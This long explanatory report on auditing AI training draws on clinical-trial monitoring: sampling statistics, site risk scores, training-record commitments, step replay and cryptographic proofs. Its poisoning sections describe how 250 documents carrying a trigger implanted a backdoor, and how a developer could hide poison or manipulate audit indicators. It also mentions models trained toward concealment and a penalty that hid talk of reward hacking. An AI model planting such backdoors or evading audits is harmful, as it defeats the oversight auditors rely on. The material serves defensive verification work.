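In TOPCAT, blood tests on a random sample of only 142 patients were enough to expose the false reports of who had taken the drug, because such reports were so common in Russia. But for ordinary trial data, sponsors long had monitors compare nearly every figure on the forms with the patients' charts, a practice called source data verification.

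### What complete checking changes

Checking every record against its source corrects few figures, according to *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014), which analysed 1,168 completed studies. All checking methods together, including automatic checks, changed 3.7% of the figures that sites had entered. In the median study, checking against the source changed 1.1%. On-site monitoring of this kind can take up to a quarter of a trial's budget. All ten researchers worked either for drug companies, which would save money by checking less, or for Medidata, which sells trial software.

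Other studies have found similarly low error rates. In *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials*, Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues (2015) rechecked more than three million data fields from three large trials. Errors remained in 0.27% of fields where monitors had checked all of a patient's data during the trial, and in 0.53% where they had checked only part. Every site had errors, and monitors would have to check about 370 more fields to avoid one error.

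The I-SPY COVID trial ran without source data verification, but a government funder asked for it afterwards. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitors then checked 340,532 fields and changed 1,234 of them, or 0.36%. The work took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, which is $18 per field checked and nearly $5,000 per field changed. The corrections changed the recorded day of recovery for nine patients but did not change any drug's result.

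Whether correcting the data changes a trial's results depends on the outcome being measured. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared a British trial's results before and after monitors had checked all 533 patients. The monitors found 29 deaths that were missing from the original data, but the estimated effect on survival stayed the same. The odds of tumour response, which depends on someone's reading of scans, were 2.45 times as high with the experimental treatment as with the standard one before the checks, and 1.67 times as high afterwards. Most of that change arose because the two datasets included different scans. The monitors also overlooked four ineligible patients whom the original data had correctly identified.

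Chart reviews are probably more useful for finding what a site has left out. Sheetz and colleagues found that sites entered 7.5% of their adverse events within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8% within a week, though they would have entered some of these anyway. A sponsor can see remotely that a scheduled blood-pressure reading is missing, but it can't see that a patient's headache went unreported, because it had no reason to expect one.

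To test whether less checking leads to worse trials, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 clinical trials to complete or reduced checking. At the reduced sites, monitors generally confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other key data for as few as 20% of patients. Independent auditors, who did not know how each site had been monitored, found no marked difference in serious breaches of the trial rules. Complete checking took 2.7 times as much time on site. The study excluded high-risk trials, and neither approach worked very well, since 62% of the audited patients had at least one major finding.

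Regulators had already changed their advice. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality* (2014), the FDA said in 2013 that focusing monitoring on the most critical data was more likely to protect patients than routinely visiting every site and verifying all the data. Under the 2016 revision of the international guideline, quoted in *Monitoring in practice*, sponsors should develop a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach".

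Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues reviewed 28 articles for *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (2024) and found no absolute measure of how accurately monitors check records against the source. They argue that sponsors should know the risk of missing critical errors before they reduce checking.

The error rate also depends on which records the checker compares. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* reports an average of 14 errors per 10,000 fields when auditors compared databases with case report forms. The average was 976 when they compared data with the original source, mostly in patient registries. An AI auditor who compares a developer's data list with the developer's own database could similarly find almost no errors, even if the annotators' original choices differ from both.

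### The chance of finding at least one fault

Suppose that a share *q* of the records is faulty and that an auditor picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *q* of being sound, so the probability that all *n* are sound is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The detection probability, which is the chance of finding at least one fault, is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If 1% of the records are faulty and the auditor wants a 95% chance of finding at least one by checking *n* records at random, 0.99^*n* must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05/ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the auditor needs to check 299 records.

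| Share of records that are faulty | Sample for a 50% chance | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a 95% chance, the auditor needs to check about 3/*q* records. The total number of records hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so the auditor needs about 299 whether there are 100,000 records or ten million. In a batch of only 1,000, checking 258 would be enough.

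If all 299 checked records are sound, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of all the records are faulty. In a set of ten million, almost 100,000 could still be faulty.

Estimating an error rate takes a larger sample than finding one error, but it can still be cheap. In the I-SPY COVID trial, a random sample of 5,000 fields would probably have put the error rate between about 0.2% and 0.5%. At $18 per field, checking that sample would have cost $90,000 instead of $6.1 million. These estimates ignore the fixed costs of visits and assume that errors occur independently across fields.

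When errors come in clusters, a large sample can provide much less information than its size suggests. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes a quality check of 59,261 supporting data points, all from 25 of the 486 patients. If a site had invented every figure for 5% of the patients, those data points would count as only 25 draws. If the 25 patients had been chosen at random, they would include at least one with invented figures about 72% of the time. An auditor who reads 10,000 consecutive documents from one training file has the same problem, because the documents may all come from the same website.

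### Who draws the sample, and when?

A simple random sample can easily miss a small group with a serious fault. A million fine-tuning examples might come from 20 suppliers, one of which provided only 10,000, 5% of them bad. Those 500 bad examples make up 0.05% of the whole, so a random sample of 2,000 would include at least one about 63% of the time. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the records into groups and draws from each. With 100 examples from each supplier, the total is still 2,000, but the chance of finding a bad example rises to 99.4%.

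A risk-weighted sample includes a larger share of the records where a fault is more likely or would do more harm. For example, *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain*, the protocol of a trial on musculoskeletal pain, requires monitors to verify all the data on consent, eligibility, main outcomes and adverse events, but only 20% of most other data. An auditor of training could similarly check every change to a reward definition but only a small share of the programming exercises.

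Unequal sampling distorts the estimated overall fault rate unless the auditor corrects for it. Suppose an auditor randomly checks 10% of the high-risk records and finds eight faults, then randomly checks 1% of the others and finds two. Each fault found represents about ten in the first group and about 100 in the second, giving estimated totals of 80 and 200. The supposedly safer records may therefore contain more faults. Two faults are too few for a precise estimate, but the result would justify a larger sample of those records.

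Whoever chooses the sample can bias it. In I-SPY COVID, sites and monitors chose which patients to check, so Abbasi and colleagues can't be sure that the error rate was equally low among the other patients. A dishonest site could have offered the charts with the fewest errors.

The auditor of a training run should draw the sample only after the developer has committed to a fixed set of records, which it can do by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, called a commitment. The auditor then picks records using random numbers that neither side could predict. If the developer knew the selection in advance, it could clean up only those records. If it could still edit the files afterwards, it could replace a bad record before handing it over, and the auditor would find nothing even in a huge sample.

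Some records will be unavailable. In *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*, Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013) asked hospitals for the notes of randomly selected patients and received 90% of the notes. Records can go missing for innocent reasons, but an auditor who quietly replaces each missing record with another makes it easy for a dishonest developer to hide faults by withholding records. It is safer to count a missing record as a fault until the developer explains why it is missing.

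A sample from the developer's list also cannot reveal a file that the developer left off it. To test for omissions, the auditor has to pick moments in the training run and check whether the data used then appear on the list.

### 250 documents among ten million

A few bad training documents can do more damage than a few wrong figures in medicine, which seldom change a result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

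Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

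An auditor who relies on random sampling would probably miss a small number of bad documents. If 250 of ten million documents are bad, the fault rate is 0.0025%, and a random sample of 10,000 has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.999975^10,000) of including at least one. The table shows the same calculation for a billion documents and gives reading times, assuming one document a minute and a 2,000-hour working year.

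| Documents in the corpus | Chance that a sample of 10,000 includes a bad one | Sample for a 95% chance | Reading time for that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 22% | About 120,000 | 1 year |
| 1 billion | 0.25% | About 12 million | 100 years |

In both cases, the auditor has to read about 1.2% of the corpus. The number of records to check hardly depends on the size of the corpus when the fault rate is fixed, but it grows in proportion to the corpus when an attacker needs only a fixed number of documents.

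These figures also assume that the reader recognises every poisoned document. If a reader recognises only a share *s* of them, the detection probability falls to 1 − (1 − *sq*)^*n*. A reader who notices half has to read twice as many documents for the same chance of detection. False alarms can also outnumber the poisoned documents. A sample of 120,000 documents from the smaller corpus would contain about three poisoned ones, but a reader who wrongly suspects one sound document in 1,000 would raise about 120 false alarms.

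A program could scan the whole corpus instead of a sample, and it should easily detect several hundred random tokens in a row. It could run on the developer's machines and report only suspicious documents, so it might still keep the training data private. But Souly and colleagues mention a technique that teaches a model a response to a particular prompt without including either the prompt or the response in the training text. Neither a person nor a program would find those documents by searching for the unwanted response.

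It is uncertain how well the figure of 250 applies to more dangerous behaviour. Producing gibberish is a simple task, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) suggests that complex behaviour needs far more poison. In a model with four billion parameters, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of training with either 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. It worked on 20% of prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus. Each result comes from a single run. If an attacker does need to poison one document in 1,000, a random sample of about 3,000 documents would probably include a poisoned one.

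Sampling is also more practical for fine-tuning data, which is much smaller and has more influence on a model's values. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If 250 of 100,000 examples were bad, an auditor who read a random sample of about 1,200 would have a 95% chance of drawing at least one. At a minute per example, this would take 20 hours.

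Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects them. That is true of an outsider who plants pages on the web, but it is true of a developer that wants to deceive its auditor only if the developer has to commit to its data before the auditor inspects it.

### Checking a sample of training steps

The formula works for training steps as well as documents. An auditor can replay a step, running it again to see whether it gives the recorded result. Suppose the auditor replays each step with a probability of 1%, and that every replay of a false step reveals it. The auditor then has a 1% chance of catching a single false step, but if there are 300, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

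If a developer secretly added 250 documents and spread them over 250 steps, replaying 1% of the steps would reveal a mismatch about 92% of the time. If the developer packed all 250 into 25 steps, the chance would fall to 22%. The auditor would not need to recognise a bad document, because any undeclared document would change the result.

Packing poisoned samples into the same batches might make them less effective. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned samples to learn the behaviour when each batch contained many of them. They suspect that learning it takes a certain number of successive updates, but they did not test this directly.

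Replay would not detect documents that an outsider had secretly added to the declared data, because the developer's record would still be accurate. It would also not detect a badly designed reward that the developer had documented accurately.

### Random selection or risk cues?

An auditor with a small budget may prefer to look where something already seems wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) discusses this choice for a different kind of audit. In the proposed audits, auditors would question the AI researchers responsible for a piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, much of which an AI may have done. If the researchers did not understand the work well enough, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it.

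They calculate that if staff would fail 25% of such audits, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If staff would fail 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. They therefore consider risk cues important when failures are rare, and suggest using automated measures that indicate a lack of human review. But they also want some of the audits to be chosen by random or stratified sampling, so that auditors can follow trends.

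The value of a cue depends on how reliable it is. Suppose that 5% of all contributions would fail an audit, and that a cue flags 20% of contributions, including half of those that would fail. Then 12.5% of the flagged contributions would fail. The table shows the chance that 40 audits find at least one failure, both when the cue works this well and when it flags only sound contributions because staff have learned to avoid triggering it.

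| How the auditor uses 40 audits | Cue works | Cue flags only sound work |
|---|---|---|
| All on flagged contributions | 99.5% | 0% |
| 20 on flagged ones, 20 at random | 97.5% | 64% |
| All at random | 87% | 87% |

In this example, choosing half of the audits at random does only two percentage points worse than relying on the cue alone when the cue works, and it prevents complete failure when the cue doesn't. The best split depends on how much the auditor trusts the cue. Random audits can also help test the cue.

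Under the proposal, auditors may drop a planned audit if they find good evidence of understanding, but they must carry out any audit selected at random. They prepare for an audit without telling the researchers, then schedule the meeting soon enough to prevent cramming. These rules have the same purpose as locking training records before drawing a sample.

### Common faults and rare ones

Sampling suits faults that affect a noticeable share of the records and are recognisable to a reader. If 5% of preference pairs reward an answer that falsely claims success, a random sample of 59 pairs will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Once the auditor finds one, they know that the dataset needs attention, though checking the other pairs would give a more precise estimate of how common the fault is.

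Some widespread faults are not visible in any single record. Suppose that annotators should be indifferent between two equally accurate answers, but choose the more flattering one 55% of the time. Each choice looks reasonable on its own, so the auditor has to count choices across about 1,300 pairs to have a 95% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance threshold. The mild pressure towards concealment that worries Apollo Research could be similarly hard to see in single records, and an auditor might find it only by comparing many scored attempts.

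Random sampling is unlikely to catch a few harmful documents in a huge corpus or a single altered training step. The auditor can improve the odds by concentrating on small, influential datasets, data from unfamiliar suppliers and files that the developer added late. But if a harmful document looks like ordinary text, an auditor who samples it will probably still let it pass.

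## Do site risk scores pick out the sites that need a visit?

Monitors can't visit every site often, so many sponsors rank the sites and visit those that look worst. The sponsor tracks several key risk indicators at each site, such as the rate of missing data, sets a threshold for each indicator, and combines the indicators into a site risk score. Unlike the statistical scores built from p-values, these scores usually involve no test of whether chance could explain a result. Cragg and colleagues point out that a sponsor can therefore use them from the first patient onwards.

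### Building a score

The sponsor chooses indicators by asking which faults would most harm patients or the trial's result, and which numbers those faults would change. For example, staff who never ask patients about side effects will report few of them. One indicator in *Does Central Monitoring Lead to Higher Quality?* is therefore a site's number of non-serious adverse events per patient visit, and both high and low values can signal a problem.

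Thresholds are often a matter of judgment. In a trial of more than 25,000 people, Valdés-Márquez, Hopewell and colleagues used half the median rate of serious adverse events as a cut-off, which they call arbitrary (*A key risk indicator approach to central statistical monitoring*, 2011). They also looked for sites where staff kept the electronic form open only briefly, which may mean the staff rushed the visit.

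The simplest score gives one point for each threshold crossed, but a sponsor can give some indicators more weight. The FDA has a more elaborate score for choosing which sites to inspect. FDA experts identified 21 relevant attributes and ranked their importance, and an algorithm weights and combines them (Hein, Rantou and Schuette, 2019, *Comparing methods for clinical investigator site inspection selection*).

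Suppose a blood-pressure trial has three sites with 50 patients each. The sponsor gives three points for missing final readings, because the trial's result depends on them, and fewer for slow paperwork.

| Indicator | Threshold | Points | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final readings missing | Over 10% | 3 | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| Adverse events per visit | Under 0.10 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
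| Expected forms not received | Over 20% | 1 | 8% | 25% | 2% |
| Queries unanswered after three months | Over 50% | 1 | 30% | 60% | 5% |
| **Site risk score** | | | **3** | **2** | **0** |

The sponsor decided in advance that three points would trigger a visit and one or two would trigger a phone call, so it visits site A, calls site B and leaves site C alone. If every indicator had counted for one point, site B would have ranked above site A because of its slow paperwork.

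The yes-or-no thresholds also make the score sensitive to small changes. If one more patient at site A had attended the final visit, the share of missing readings would have been exactly 10%, and the site's score would have dropped from three to zero. A score based on the size of each figure would avoid such jumps.

Tolerance limits, unlike site indicators, are acceptable ranges that a sponsor sets for the whole trial. In the example, nine of the 150 patients (6%) lack a final reading, which would exceed a limit of 5%. If every site were missing 8% of its final readings, the trial would exceed that limit even though no site crossed its own threshold. *Risk-Based Quality Management* recommends choosing only two or three such limits, focused on patients' safety, the main outcomes and enrolling the right patients.

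### Flagged sites against matched sites

The best test of whether triggers predict problems is TEMPER, which Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) describe in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*. They worked with three large cancer trials that already used triggers to decide which sites to visit. Each time a trial team chose a flagged site, a computer program proposed a site with a low trigger score, a similar number of patients and a similar length of time recruiting. Monitors visited both sites, usually within four weeks of each other, and made the same planned checks.

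The researchers counted sites where monitors found at least one major or critical fault that nobody had identified before. They had expected such faults at about 70% of flagged sites, and designed the study to detect a difference if the rate at unflagged sites was 40% or lower. The table gives the results for 42 pairs.

| Faults counted | Flagged sites | Matched sites | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
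|---|---|---|---|
| All major or critical faults | 88% | 81% | 7 points (−8 to 23) |
| Leaving out repeat consent | 86% | 60% | 26 points (8 to 44) |
| Leaving out all consent faults | 69% | 45% | 24 points (3 to 44) |
| Critical faults only | 36% | 19% | 17 points (−2 to 35) |

On the main measure, the triggers hardly separated the two groups. Cragg and colleagues calculate a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 62%. By design, half of the visited sites had been flagged, so flagging sites at random would have given about 50% for each.

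The result was weak partly because almost every site had a fault of some kind. Over 70% of the major and critical findings concerned consent, mostly repeat consent, which sites must sometimes obtain when information about a drug's side effects changes. None of the triggers measured whether sites had done this on time, so they could have predicted those failures only by chance.

Before anyone analysed the results, a review committee that did not know which sites were flagged recommended a separate analysis that left out repeat consent. The better figures in that analysis therefore deserve some weight. But even on those figures, 60% of the unflagged sites had a major fault, which a sponsor that skipped those sites would have missed.

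The triggers were also poor predictors of faults. The trial teams had not tested whether they predicted anything before using them. Only three were even modestly associated with faults: slow answers to data queries, protocol deviations, and "general concern", which was partly the team's subjective impression of a site. With so many triggers and outcomes to compare, some of these associations could be due to chance. Two popular triggers, high recruitment and late forms, had no clear predictive value.

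None of the faults that Stenning and colleagues found at the sites would have undermined a trial's results. Many "major" findings, such as a missing signature on a consent form, were important for one patient but were weak evidence of whether the site's data were reliable. A score designed to flag risks to the trial's result could therefore seem to perform poorly when judged against a list of all rule breaches.

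### Can central data predict a failed inspection?

In *Central site monitoring*, Lindblad, Manukyan and colleagues (2014) ran a stricter test on data from four new drug applications, two of which the FDA had found unreliable after inspecting sites. The analysts knew that two were unreliable, but not which two, or which sites inspectors had visited.

They examined eight indicators, including enrolment speed, visit dates, missing data, last digits and whether patients' values varied too little. A site was rated "high concern" if it had one anomaly in the randomisation or the main outcome, or more than three other serious anomalies. One to three serious anomalies meant moderate concern, and trivial ones meant mild concern.

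The analysts correctly identified both bad applications. The table compares their ratings with what inspectors had found at 21 sites.

| Inspectors' verdict | Sites | High concern | Mild or moderate concern | No concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problems | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Minor problems | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| No problems | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

If monitors had visited only the sites rated high concern, they would have gone to five of the six seriously bad sites and only one of the other 15. If they had visited every site with any level of concern, they would also have gone to five of the six clean sites. What monitors do at each level therefore matters as much as the score.

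At one of the bad sites, two patients should have received drug A for every one who received drug B, but nine patients in a row received drug B. If each assignment had been independent, the chance of any particular nine patients all receiving drug B would be about one in 20,000. Inspectors had found that the site had not followed the procedures for keeping staff blind to the treatment. The sponsors had already monitored these trials, so the central analysis found problems that monitors reading individual records had missed.

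These results are better than TEMPER's, but they come from few sites, and all five correctly identified bad sites belonged to one application. The analysts also judged many of the patterns by eye, so another team might rate the same sites differently. Lindblad and colleagues doubt that a fixed algorithm would work for every trial.

Different scores can also pick different sites. Hein and colleagues compared the FDA's expert score with CluePoints' statistical software on five applications. The average rank correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Even the same software ranked sites differently when it analysed individual patients rather than summaries for each site, with an average correlation of 0.29. An auditor who receives only summaries might therefore investigate the wrong sites. There were too few inspection results to establish which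 method was most accurate.

A newer attempt has not solved the problem. In *Measuring What Matters in Trial Operations*, Bozzetti, Lo Cascio and colleagues (2025) used data on 513 trials at six Italian hospitals to reduce 126 possible indicators to a four-item score. The score's area under the curve was only 0.628, where chance would give 0.5. The teams running the trials both rated the indicators and judged their own performance, which should have made agreement easier.

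### What happens when monitors visit less?

A score that ranks sites badly could still do little harm if routine visits prevent few faults. ADAMON, a comparison of complete and reduced checking by Brosteanu and colleagues, is relevant here. In its medium-risk trials, monitors in the reduced group generally visited sites with noticeable problems at least three times a year and checked key data for at least half of their patients, compared with one visit a year and a fifth of patients at other sites.

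Complete checking brought at most a small benefit. After allowing for differences between trials and sites, the researchers estimated that it could lower the share of patients with major faults by at most about eight percentage points. They also found no sign that either approach prevented faults. ADAMON therefore supports fewer visits, but it does not show that the monitors gave the extra visits to the right sites.

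Reduced checking had one possible drawback. Sites had never reported 31% of the serious adverse events that auditors found to be late or missing from the reports, compared with 18% under complete checking.

Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 systematic review, found only eight studies that compared monitoring methods prospectively. It found moderate-certainty evidence that risk-based monitoring is no worse than extensive visits. Combining two studies, it estimated that monitors were 1.83 times as likely to find major faults on triggered visits as on untriggered ones. The confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 6.55, so triggered visits might be much more likely to find major faults, or less likely. Cochrane calls for more evidence on which indicators identify sites with problems.

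Trials still use triggers to decide when a site needs a visit. *A multicentred two-arm parallel single-blind superiority randomised controlled trial*, a protocol published in December 2025 for a study of psychological treatments, is one example. Using triggers is defensible if the alternative is to choose sites by habit, but a low score is weak evidence that a site is sound.

### Why a bad site can have a clean score

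Site C had the best score in the worked example, but it might be the worst of the three. None of its final readings are missing, but its staff may have invented readings for patients who never came back. An honest site with the same absences would report them and lose three points, because indicators based on reported faults give better scores to sites that don't report them.

Even a score calculated honestly covers only the data that reach the sponsor. In Lindblad and colleagues' study, the seriously bad site that the analysts missed had poor records of what happened to the trial drugs. The analysts never received those records, so no formula applied to their data could have found the fault.

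A site that knows the indicators can also manipulate them. If each of site C's 50 patients makes ten visits, its staff need to report only 50 adverse events to avoid the threshold of 0.10 per visit. They could record one mild headache per patient and leave out everything serious. They could also clear overdue queries by guessing the answers. Neither TEMPER nor ADAMON measured how often sites do this, and TEMPER's monitors did not explicitly tell sites about the study or the reason for a visit.

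Sponsors can make it harder for sites to avoid visits by manipulating their risk scores. They can keep some thresholds private, change them during the trial and visit some sites at random. They can also use numbers that software records automatically, such as how long a form stayed open. But an AI developer may control both the software and the logs, so it could manipulate almost any indicator it calculates itself.

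### A proposal for model training

The five indicators below are a proposed way to adapt these scores to the units auditors would monitor in training, such as reinforcement learning environments, data suppliers or whole runs. They are untested, and auditors would need to adjust the thresholds after seeing some ordinary runs.

| Proposed indicator | What to measure | What a developer could report without revealing data |
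|---|---|---|
| Undocumented reward changes | Versions of the reward code that ran without an entry in the change log | The number of versions and a fingerprint of each |
| Gaps in logs | Share of training steps with missing or incomplete entries | The share, and when the gaps occurred |
| Unexplained jumps in behaviour | Changes in test results between checkpoints that no recorded intervention explains | The size of each change, though the explanation may be confidential |
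| Late record corrections | Entries that staff edited after a deadline or after learning of an audit | The number and timing of the edits |
| Past findings | Confirmed faults in the same team's or supplier's earlier work | The number and seriousness, with confidential details removed |

Undocumented reward changes should carry the most weight, because a small change to a reward can affect everything the model learns afterwards. One such change could trigger an inspection of the reward code on the developer's machines, much as one anomaly in the main outcome was enough for high concern in Lindblad and colleagues' scheme. A short gap in the logs might require only a written explanation, unless it coincides with a change to the reward or the data.

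A developer that finds and repairs its own mistakes should not get a worse score than one that leaves them alone. The indicator for late corrections should therefore mainly count those that lack a reason or that staff made after learning which records the auditor would check.

Jumps in behaviour are harder to judge because test results vary by chance. Suppose an auditor tests each checkpoint on 1,000 fresh prompts, and the share of deceptive answers rises from 5% to 8%. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur in about 0.65% of comparisons. An auditor who tracks 20 behaviours across 21 checkpoints makes 400 comparisons, so chance alone would produce two or three alarms of this size.

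Google's misplaced penalty made the model's reasoning look cleaner, so the indicator has to flag unexplained falls as well as rises. If the 61% drop in talk of hacking had been spread evenly over 20 intervals between checkpoints, each interval would have shown a fall of less than 5%, so the auditor should compare each checkpoint with the first one as well as with the one before it.

The penalty might not have triggered the reward indicator. If staff had logged a change to the reward code without noticing that it affected the wrong text, the indicator would have had no undocumented version to count. Tolerance limits for the whole run would help with faults like this, which can affect every environment at once. For example, the developer could declare in advance how far talk of hacking may fall before it must investigate.

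Most of these figures reveal little about the training data, but a developer could falsely report zeros, so the auditor would need to calculate them with a program it has checked, using records the developer can no longer change. Test results should come from the auditor's own prompts where possible, because a developer that knows the prompts could train the model to do well on them.

Auditors could test the indicators the way TEMPER did. They would pair each flagged environment with an unflagged one of similar size, and reviewers would inspect the rewards and rollouts of both without knowing which one was flagged. TEMPER took about three years to collect its 42 pairs of visits. A large training run can include hundreds of environments, so a developer willing to open them could supply that many pairs from a single run.

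## How can training be verified without handing over the data?

A developer can make a training run verifiable by locking its records before the check and having someone else repeat randomly chosen parts of the run. Repeating them requires the data, but a sealed processor or a neutral inspector can do it instead of the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, lets the developer prove its claims without giving the data to anyone outside the company, but it takes far more computation.

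### Commit first, then replay

The developer first commits to the data, the code, the settings and the random seed, a number that determines the order of the data and every other random choice in the run. To commit to a file, the developer applies a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing one comma in the file would give a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

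For a large dataset, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing every record, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until only one string remains. The developer publishes only that string. If the auditor later asks for one record out of a million, the developer hands over that record and about 20 of the intermediate hashes, enough to recompute the published string. If a record is short, such as a preference label of "A" or "B", anyone could hash each possible value and see which matches, so the developer should mix a secret random number into each record before hashing it.

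The training itself is a long series of steps, each of which is a function:

(θ_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = *f*(θ_t, s_t, *d*_t).

Here θ_t is the model's weights before step *t*, and *d*_t is the batch of examples for that step. The optimizer state, s_t, is mostly running averages of earlier adjustments, which help determine how far each weight moves. The function *f* is the training code. A checker who has the inputs to step 5,000 can therefore calculate its result without repeating the 4,999 steps before it. If the developer secretly added a document to the batch, the calculated weights will differ from the recorded ones.

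The checker picks steps at random after the developer has committed to them. The chance of catching a fault follows the same formula as for sampled records.

Even an honest replay rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. In double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small discrepancies build up over many steps. The checker therefore has to accept results within some tolerance, and a dishonest developer could try to hide a change small enough to fall within it.

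### Who can replay private data?

One option is trusted hardware, a processor that runs code its owner cannot see or alter and can sign a statement of what it ran. The developer sends encrypted data to the processor, which repeats the training step and reports only whether its results match the developer's. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's isolation.

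A neutral person whom both sides accept could also do the replay on the developer's machines, much as a clinical trial monitor reads patient charts at the hospital. An inspector can notice bad data as well as wrong arithmetic, but might also remember a trade secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving this kind of work to an AI system that reads sensitive data and releases only a harmless result. It estimated that this was one to four years away and warned that models would have to get better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks are a particular problem here because safety training data are full of them.

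The third option is for the developer to do the calculation itself and prove that it did so correctly. In a typical zero-knowledge proof, the developer rewrites the calculation as a very long list of equations between whole numbers and commits to all the values. It then answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false. The answers reveal nothing about the values, and the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip or an inspector.

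However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs do not hide the training procedure, which is built into the check and is often a trade secret. In Apollo Research's terms, the proofs protect diffuse secrets but expose some concentrated ones.

The best method depends on the audit. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when the parties want to rely on cryptography alone. It favors sampling for large, continuous workloads, and trusted hardware when both sides accept the chip.

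### The first schemes

Researchers introduced proof of learning in 2021 as a way to settle who owns a model. The owner shows a record of the training, and a checker replays parts of it. Other researchers later showed that people could forge the records used in these early schemes.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which they named proof of training data. The developer has to convince a checker that particular data produced particular weights, and the check should work even against a developer willing to spend more computing power on cheating than on the original run. The developer hands over its data, code and checkpoints, and the checker replays a few of the segments between checkpoints. A segment passes if

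‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / [½(‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖)] < ε.

W_{i−1} and W_i are the recorded weights at the start and end of the segment, Ŵ_i is the result of the replay, and ‖ ‖ measures the distance between two sets of weights. The formula divides the gap between the two results by the average distance the weights moved. If the recorded and replayed weights each moved 10 units and ended 0.05 units apart, the error is 0.5%, which would pass with a tolerance ε of 1%.

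Replaying every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so Choi and colleagues added a test that takes less. A model briefly becomes unusually good at predicting the text it has just trained on. In their experiments, which used GPT-2 and models of up to a billion parameters, this improvement appeared right after the segment that contained the text. If a checkpoint doesn't show it, the developer probably skipped some of the data it declared. The researchers' methods can add as little as 1.3% to the computation the run requires.

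Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient checker will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, and Souly and colleagues have since planted a backdoor with only 250 documents. Choi and colleagues also left confidentiality to future work, so their checker sees all the data.

### A record of every step

In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Liu and Sharma tried to close both gaps for entire pretraining runs. Their program runs alongside the training and, at each step, records fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step.

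Fully hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program hashes a smaller sketch of them. It makes the sketch by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with far fewer columns, which point in random directions at right angles to one another. If the fixed matrix has *l* columns, a developer can change the weights without changing the sketch only by altering at least *l* + 1 weights in the same row, so that the changes cancel out in all *l* directions.

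The records form a hash chain. Each one includes a hash of the record before it and a signature made with a key that expires after a single step. If the developer later edited the record of step 500, it would no longer match the hash in the record of step 501, and the key needed to sign a replacement would have expired.

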